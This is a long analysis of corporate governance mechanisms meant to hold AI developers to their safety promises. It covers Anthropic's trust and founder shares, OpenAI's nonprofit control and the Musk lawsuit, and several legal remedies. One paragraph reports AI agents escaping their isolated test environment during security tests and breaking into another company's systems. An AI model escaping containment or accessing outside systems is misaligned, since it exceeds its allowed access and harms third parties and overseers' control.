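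Stein-Perlman's worry about shareholders has partly come true. The trust is now fairly safe from people who bought Anthropic stock to make money, but less safe from the company's seven founders, who are also shareholders. The founders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

A supermajority's power to overrule the trust can affect behaviour even if nobody ever uses it. Trustees who know that the founders and employees can overrule them have a reason to avoid fights they might lose, and outsiders would see only a trust that never objected. But overruling the trust in public would embarrass a company that tells customers and recruits how much it cares about safety, which gives the trustees some leverage even if they would lose in the end.

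### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose all seven board seats are filled and Anthropic has a new model that would earn billions of dollars a year. Its safety staff think the model is above a danger threshold. The four directors the trust elected want to delay it for six months, and the founders want to release it now because a rival already has a similar model.

The directors have to hear about the problem before the release, and they probably would. KSL reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both joined the board through the trust. But the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, so the directors might first have to insist that the decision is theirs.

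They then vote. If the three directors whom the founders elected stay together, the result depends on the trust's four:

- If all four vote for the delay, they win by four to three.
- If one of them sides with the founders, the release goes ahead by four to three.
- If one of their seats is empty, the vote is three to three. Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive would break the tie, as long as he was on the board and had no conflict of interest.

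An empty seat is a realistic possibility. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had put on the board, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For more than four months, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, the trust had the right to choose most of the directors but had chosen only three of the six in office. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken a tie in the founders' favour. The same problem could recur if whoever must give the additional approval for one of the four seats refuses.

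Now suppose all four vote for the delay. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them much. They can replace the three directors they elected, but not the trust's four. They can't remove the trust's powers by changing the charter either, because the board would have to propose the change first. If Dario Amodei ignored the decision, the same four could dismiss him.

The founders would therefore have to turn to the employees. Together they could try to use whatever power they have to overrule the trust, or the founders could threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. That threat needs no legal basis, and it worked at OpenAI in 2023, when employees wanted Sam Altman back. Anthropic's employees own stock, so a delay would cost them money, and many have followed the founders for years. But many also joined because they were worried about AI, and they might well side with colleagues who had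 found a real danger. Nobody knows which side they would take, but it would probably depend a lot on how frightening the test results were.

If one of their directors starts to waver, the trustees can remove that director and elect another. Three trustees are enough to do this when all five seats on the trust are filled. This power is most useful before a dispute, because directors who know that the trustees care about a promise will take it seriously from the start. Once a release is days away, finding, vetting and electing a suitable replacement would take too long.

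So on paper the trust's directors can delay the model, if all four are in office, find out in time and agree. No outside group can do as much at Meta or SpaceX. But the delay might not last, because the founders and employees could use their legal power over the trust or walk out. Anthropic's dependence on money from its cloud and chip suppliers would add to the pressure.

The founders could also be more cautious than the trust. According to Vonk, their letter in the prospectus says they may move more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. If the founders wanted to delay a release and the trust's four directors thought the danger exaggerated, the directors could order the release by the same four votes to three. A trust made up of careful generalists might be less worried about AI than the founders are. The structure gives power to the trustees' judgement, whether or not it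 is more cautious than the founders'.

### What the trust has done so far

The clearest known use of the trust's power is choosing directors. It first chose Kreps in 2024, then Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Narasimhan in April 2026. Liddell also joined in 2026. Because the other directors account for all the remaining seats, loops infers that the trust chose him too. By October, Hastings was the board's lead independent director. These directors are experienced and don't depend on Anthropic for their careers, and they would be harder to pressure than a board of the founders' friends.

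But the trust was slow to use its rights. Under the original plan, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. As of mid-2024, it was due to gain a second seat in July and a third in November. Hastings joined only in May 2025, about ten months late, and no third director joined that year. An unused seat gives the trustees no vote on the board. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees were searching carefully or didn't think the matter urgent.

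It is much harder to find a decision that the trustees changed. They advise in private, so they may have talked Anthropic out of bad ideas without anyone else knowing. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, mentions two examples of the company's restraint from its prospectus: Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The prospectus presents these as the company's own choices. They are evidence that its leaders sometimes give up revenue, but not that the trust made them do it.

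A better test of the trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The board had to consult the trust before approving the change, and directors chosen by the trust already held about half the seats. The board approved the change, and no trustee is known to have objected publicly. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, or objected privately and lost. An outsider who had relied on the promise could not find out which, and would have had no way to ask the trustees to enforce the promise.

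The trust's designers could reasonably answer that they never meant the trustees to run the company or rule on each promise. Trustees who intervened constantly would make Anthropic hard to manage, and good directors would refuse to serve. The trust's main purpose is to change whom the directors answer to, and it can do that without removing any of them. That also means the trustees' silence so far is as consistent with quiet success as with having no influence. The trustees could make it easier to tell which is true by publishing a short yearly account of what they were consulted on, what they advised and whether Anthropic followed the advice.

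Members of the public have no vote in choosing the trustees and little legal power over them. Because the LTBT serves a purpose rather than particular people, it has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting them. Under the original agreement, only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the LTBT's terms, although the trust exists to benefit everyone else.

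### When the founders leave

The founders' extra votes have no fixed expiry date. A founder leaves the Founder LLC if they die, leave Anthropic, sell too many shares or are dismissed for serious misconduct or a similar cause. Class F ends once the number of founders remaining, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. Vonk guesses this could happen in five years or thirty. It could take even longer because, according to the Reuters story, founders' successors also count towards the minimum.

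Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders choose now. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some directors in any one year. Companies have traditionally used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers.

Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its four seats and would no longer face a group of founders with most of the general vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The filing also covers the possibility that Class T ends or passes to someone who doesn't share the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but as the *Drakes Landing* ruling showed, those provisions leave directors a great deal of freedom. A hostile owner of the Class T share could therefore do much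 as it liked by choosing directors who agreed with it.

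## Test control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

Anthropic's trust is not known to have removed a director, so outsiders can only guess what would happen if it did. OpenAI's nonprofit board went further in November 2023 and dismissed the chief executive, the strongest step a board can take to protect a company's mission, but it had to reinstate him within days. The nonprofit now has different powers, which two state attorneys general negotiated in 2025.

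### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It had no shareholders, its directors chose their own successors, and it aimed to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Donations turned out to be far too small for this. In 2019, the board moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors were capped at 100 times their money, so $10 million could earn them at most $1 billion.

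The nonprofit's directors had full control of the subsidiary, although by 2023 the nonprofit held only about 2% of its equity, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion for a 49% stake, without getting a board seat. Formally, the nonprofit had more power than Anthropic's trust has today, because it ran the company itself and investors could not override it.

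### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The three outside members were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever and the outside members formed a majority. At noon on Friday 17 November they told Altman in a video call that he was fired, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

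Over the weekend, OpenAI's managers and its investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to reverse its decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday. By 22 November the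 board had agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What undid the decision

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but he returned without any court action after 91% of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. People who resign in protest usually risk their income, but these employees could expect to move to a company that had plenty of computing power and already held rights to much of OpenAI's technology.

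Microsoft's offer also weakened the argument that destroying OpenAI might serve its mission, because staff who left would have continued the same work at Microsoft, which no nonprofit controlled. By Monday the board could influence only whether Altman built advanced AI at OpenAI or at a company where it had no say, not whether he built it.

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is impossible to tell how many signed for this reason rather than out of loyalty to Altman, fear for the company or pressure from colleagues.

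The board made things worse by not explaining itself. It publicly complained about Altman's candour but never gave an example, though it had some. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, according to later press reports that Fried and Reiter cite. Two days after the dismissal, the directors told staff in a memo that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission", but still didn't say what he had done. Employees who might have sided with the board had almost no evidence to support its decision.

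### Whether the dismissal was about safety

Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the reason for Altman's dismissal, although the independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. They cite reports that some directors thought he was commercialising products too quickly, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

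The review warrants caution because the new board commissioned it and OpenAI published only a summary. But Shear, whom the old board had chosen, also said at the time that the old board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The two explanations also overlap, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either, even if they have no concerns about a particular model.

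The episode is strong evidence that a guardian can do little with its legal power when staff and funders can leave together. It is much weaker evidence about boards that enforce a particular safety promise, because this board never cited one. If the directors had published test results showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, some of the 700 employees might not have signed the letter. Altman was also unusually popular with his staff, and the board had not prepared its main funder for the news. A board that cited a broken safety promise and prepared its main funder could do better, though it would still need enough people to stay.

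### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in areas such as health and education. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap.

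The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and OpenAI needed both to accept the plan. After talks with them, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would also be a large shareholder. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. This is a clear case of outside enforcement, because two public officials prevented OpenAI's leaders and investors from ending the nonprofit's control as they wanted.

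The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. It gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, its 26% stake and special Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On the October 2025 figures, and with one vote per share, the other shareholders held 74% of the company, so two-thirds of their votes came to 49.3% of the whole. Microsoft had 27% and everyone else 47%. The others therefore needed Microsoft, and Microsoft needed nearly half of them. (OpenAI has issued a lot of stock since, so these proportions have changed.)

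Fried and Reiter think shareholders' power to remove directors has "little bite" because the Foundation can immediately choose a replacement. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could remove individual directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Both points seem right. Shareholders can't take over the board this way, but a director who wants to keep the job has a reason not to annoy them.

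The nonprofit lost a lot in the exchange. OpenAI once reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032, as Fortune reported. The nonprofit also gave up its claim to all profits above the cap. In return it got its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain points out that this right could tempt the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

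### What the California memorandum requires

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is only six pages long. Delaware's conditions are largely the same. The table lists the terms that matter most for a safety promise.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | It doesn't say exactly which decisions count as safety and security |
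| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | An unpublished contract sets out how the committee approves the company's actions |
| Control | Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors while it holds Class N stock | The Foundation's own board can decide to give the stock up |
| Notice | The Foundation must tell the attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights | This is a right to know in advance, not a veto |
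| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter | The company writes the report, and the meetings are private |
| Duration | The memorandum has no end date, and both sides must agree in writing to end it | A future attorney general might agree |

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may give profit as much weight as they like. In the case of the rival's dangerous model, OpenAI's directors could not justify a release by saying that customers were leaving. But they might still justify it by the mission, since a director could sincerely argue that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of a careless rival.

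The attorney general has three weeks to study a transaction, which is short for a complicated one, but the three weeks start only once he has all the important facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. If he objects and OpenAI goes ahead, he can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, and it doesn't require OpenAI to tell him before it releases a model, so he may learn about a dangerous release at the same time as everyone else.

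### Whether the committee could stop a release

The committee's first problem is learning what the company is doing. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever safety information that board gets. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

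An incident in July 2026 showed how much a committee in this position could miss. During security tests, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. Whether anyone told the committee then isn't public. Some of the models were unreleased, so the power to halt releases would not have been enough alone. The committee can also demand safeguards during development, but only if it knows that something is wrong.

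The memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters, but how that right applies after Altman or his designate approves a release depends on the unpublished contract. The company may need the committee's approval for each release, which would keep a model unreleased while members ask questions, or it may be free to release the model unless they object in time. This difference could determine whether a model is released when part-time members have only a few days to review it.

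Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said there had been no pushback. This is the best evidence so far that a mission guardian has delayed a leading developer's release of a model. Kolter gave no details of the models or the delays' consequences, so these may have been easy cases.

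### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's directors elect and remove one another. Based on the appointments announced up to September 2026, it has eleven directors, and all but Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the board of the company they oversee. If those nine, who include Altman, found the committee too strict, they could replace Kolter as chair, as long as the new chair was not also a director of the company. The attorneys general could object, but the committee has no protection against the board that appoints it.

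The committee may not be very independent. When OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024, the members besides Kolter were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All three now sit on both boards. If they are still members, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano. The memorandum requires yearly training for directors with two roles, to make sure they put the mission first, but the company's compliance officer helps provide that training.

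Christiano's appointment is still an improvement because, unlike Anthropic's current trustees, he could judge most of the test results himself. He is a former Anthropic trustee who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and has more recently evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and the safety committee in September 2026, with a non-voting observer's seat at the company.

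Christiano's arrival also gave the Foundation a second director outside the company's board about a month before the deadline, which meets Delaware's condition. California's condition is "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. "Current" could mean already in office in October 2025, in which case one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. A newcomer with Christiano's expertise is probably a better check than an existing director who left that board, so a lawsuit over the word seems unlikely.

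### How much the Foundation's control is worth

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, calls the structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He also argues that the company's success will pay for the Foundation's charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expects the safety committee to play a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

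Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had urged the attorneys general to reject an earlier version of the plan. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. When the restructuring was announced, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* also quotes him comparing the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the business.

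Kolter's testimony seven months later partly answers Weissman, since two formal requests for delay are evidence that the nonprofit has influenced releases. But Weissman's comparison still has some merit. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is hard to reconcile with a structure in which the nonprofit is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

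Jesse Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, which Fried thinks is "probably not going to do anything crazy" soon. He and Reiter think the board may well put profit or growth first, and that the attorneys general may lack the will or the means to prevent this. But they also warn that a later board could do too much, harm investors and still fail at its mission. They base this warning on Altman's 2023 dismissal and on what happened at an ice cream company.

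### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought it in 2000. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board of eleven directors, nine of whom were independent, chose their own successors and could not be removed by Unilever. The board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

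The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 to drop a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. If so, a board without control of the budget persuaded the company's owner to give up savings for the sake of a town.

The open conflict began in July 2021. The board, chaired by the activist Anuradha Mittal, wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and East Jerusalem. Avi Zinger, who held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel, also sold it in those territories, and Israeli law barred him from refusing customers because of where they lived. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that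 it had not agreed to this and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

Unilever faced most of the backlash. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and shareholders and Zinger sued. Its market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, though it had also just published disappointing results, so the dispute wasn't the only cause. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who had told Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, joined the company's board in July 2022, and the chief executive announced his retirement two months later.

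In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Israeli business, with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He can sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the occupied territories. The board sued Unilever and won a settlement that December, which included $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The board sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked its public statements.

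Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum limited directors to nine years, counting past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the parent company had appointed. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

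Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board put investors' money at risk to remove Altman, but he stayed and most of the directors left, while Sutskever and Murati later went off to start competing companies. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.)

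*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It treats the case as one of a parent company with different motives mistreating a subsidiary with a social mission, and it identifies the danger as "an unchecked parent corporation". On this view, the directors needed more protection.

On enforcement, this second reading fits the facts better. The directors' rights looked secure until Unilever transferred the Israeli business and Magnum rewrote the rules on who could serve. Fried and Reiter are right that the directors misjudged their position, and they argue plausibly that a boycott had little to do with the original mission, which concerned issues such as sustainable farming and fair trade. The parallel with OpenAI is weaker than they suggest, because OpenAI's directors may not have been acting on safety. Two failures are also too few to show that guardians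 usually backfire.

The two boards lost in a similar way, though. Each had legal authority over an organisation, but the people it was trying to restrain could take what mattered somewhere else. Unilever gave the Israeli business to Zinger, and OpenAI's staff were ready to go to Microsoft. Under the 2025 settlement, OpenAI can't sell its material assets without the Foundation's written approval, but the Foundation still can't stop the staff from leaving.

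## Find who can sue or fine the company

The attorneys general who made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control used centuries-old charity law. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, regulators can act against deceptive claims to customers, and since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. The remedy is often money, which often goes to people other than those the company's promise was meant to protect.

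### Charity law

A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors, and the people it serves are usually too numerous and too loosely connected with it to have a claim. The state attorney general can therefore investigate a charity, sue directors who misuse its assets and ask a court to undo a deal. This power covers only charitable assets. OpenAI is the only leading American developer controlled by a charity, so an attorney general could not use charity law to hold Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX to a promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected politicians with many other cases, and if they decide not to act, members of the public normally can't sue instead.

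Traditionally donors couldn't either, because a gift belongs to the charity once the donor has made it. California has relaxed this rule. In 1964 its supreme court ruled that people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, could sue. In 2005 an appeal court allowed a suit by a donor who had paid for a professorship of heart and chest surgery at UCLA and complained that the university had never appointed anyone qualified. But donors must have given the money for a specific purpose. Most gifts are for a charity's general purposes, and these create no trust that the donor could enforce.

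### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, a third of it as office rent. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court. He claimed that he gave the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that turning it into a closed, profit-making business therefore breached a charitable trust. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had deceived him about their plans and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

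OpenAI replied that the gifts came with no conditions, and that Musk had known about the for-profit plans and wanted control himself. By 2024 he also owned a competitor, xAI.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she wrote that if the donations had created one, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune (2025) took this as a strong sign that she would then have been inclined to stop the conversion. California's attorney general declined to join the suit that April and negotiated with OpenAI instead.

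In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* is the most useful part of the case for other donors, though other courts don't have to follow it. OpenAI argued that Musk had lost any right to sue by giving mostly through intermediary funds, which legally owned the money. She disagreed because Musk had told the funds where to send the money and they had done so. She also rejected the argument that a donor's condition must add something to the charity's existing mission. On her reading of California law, someone who gives to a nonprofit on condition that it remain one may have created an enforceable trust. She left it to the trial to settle whether Musk had attached that condition.

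The order also quotes Brockman's private notes from November 2017, when he and Altman were assuring Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a for-profit company with a social purpose.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified, as did two of the directors who had fired Altman in 2023. The judge excluded the question of whether AI might destroy humanity, so the case was about OpenAI's structure and money more than its safety promises.

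On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim, so he would lose if he had discovered the breach, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary it had created in 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the subsidiary's terms in 2018, and Musk wrote in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profits, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

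The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He will find it hard to win, because when he should have noticed the breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom reopen such questions. Goldman quotes the judge as seeing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

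No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, let alone whether OpenAI broke one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, which was about the time limit. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, therefore went too far when he told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts".

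Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI, for example, changed in steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor has little to sue over after the first step, but may be too late if they wait for the last. California's attorney general is in a better position, with ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) take the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Few donors could pay for such a suit, and Musk had a competing company to promote. Still, the case helped detection a lot, because without it the public would probably not have seen Brockman's notes or heard Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's requests for delay.

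### Investors misled about safety

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it also gave the buyers a right to sue over its prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can claim damages if the prospectus contained a false statement that mattered to investors, or left out something that made it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For someone who still holds the shares:

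damages per share = price paid (up to the offering price) − value when the suit begins

Suppose a prospectus had said that every model passed a safety test, when several had failed it, and the shares fell from $83 to $60 once the truth came out. A buyer of 100 shares could claim up to $2,300. The buyers of all 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering could together claim nearly $26 billion, though the company would owe less if it proved that part of the fall had other causes. No American AI law could make a developer pay anything close to this amount.

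But the money goes to investors. If the failed tests led to a cyberattack on a hospital, the patients would get nothing from the suit, and the court would not order the company to improve its safeguards. The claim also depends on a fall in the share price. A developer could secretly weaken its tests, release models faster and earn more, and its shareholders would have lost nothing until somebody found out. And if the company sincerely meant a promise when it sold the shares, dropping it two years later doesn't make it a false statement.

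Risk warnings weaken these claims further. Courts read a prospectus as a whole, so a confident sentence about safety may not mislead a reasonable investor if the prospectus also includes a specific warning. Anthropic's prospectus warned about gaps in its testing and monitoring, so an investor who lost money because of them would struggle to argue that the company had hidden them. Vague reassurance is also hard to sue over, because courts would probably treat a statement that a company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" as opinion or sales talk.

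Warning investors about a risk protects a company much less once the risk has become real. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google didn't disclose the flaw, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over those reports to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it warned that its models "could" escape their controls when it knew that one already had.

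Investors sometimes win lawsuits against very powerful people. Former Twitter shareholders won a jury verdict against Musk in a class action alleging that he manipulated the share price before buying the company. Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026) reports that he is appealing. SpaceX's ban on class actions would make such a suit much harder for its shareholders.

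The Securities and Exchange Commission can also fine companies for misleading investors about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers paid it a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. The same principle would apply to a company that exaggerated the safety of its AI to investors.

### Customers, contracts and people who get hurt

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking a published promise. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so it usually starts by getting an order or a settlement that forbids the conduct. If the company then disobeys, the FTC can seek large penalties. Facebook settled with the FTC over broken privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that settlement.

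The FTC could in principle do the same with a safety promise, but it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices. That is easy to show for a privacy setting but harder for a 30-page policy on biological weapons that hardly any customer has read. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and in California they can seek a penalty for a first offence.

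A contract gives its parties stronger rights than consumer law does, but it seldom helps anyone else. A large customer could insist on a term requiring the developer to follow its safety framework, and stop paying if it doesn't. Members of the public could not enforce that term unless the parties had meant to give them that right. Informal understandings are even weaker. Musk originally claimed that OpenAI had broken an implied contract with him, but he dropped that claim in October 2025, when the judge made him choose between it and his claim of unjust enrichment.

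People injured by a model can sue even if the developer promised nothing. Murray and Andhov report that OpenAI faces dozens of suits, including consumer protection claims and one for wrongful death. If courts hold developers liable for such harm, the developers will have a financial reason to prevent it, whatever their policies promise. But these suits come after the injury, and the plaintiff has to prove that the model caused it. Lawsuits would also be a poor deterrent against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer, since the company can't pay more than it has.

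### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California passed the first American law aimed at the most capable models in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The new law is the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. The European Union's AI Act also covers many other uses of AI, so the table includes only its rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

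| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if they operate in New York | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
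| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of the training data |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious risks | No protection in the act | The EU's general whistleblower law applies |
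| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and the financial services regulator | The European Commission |

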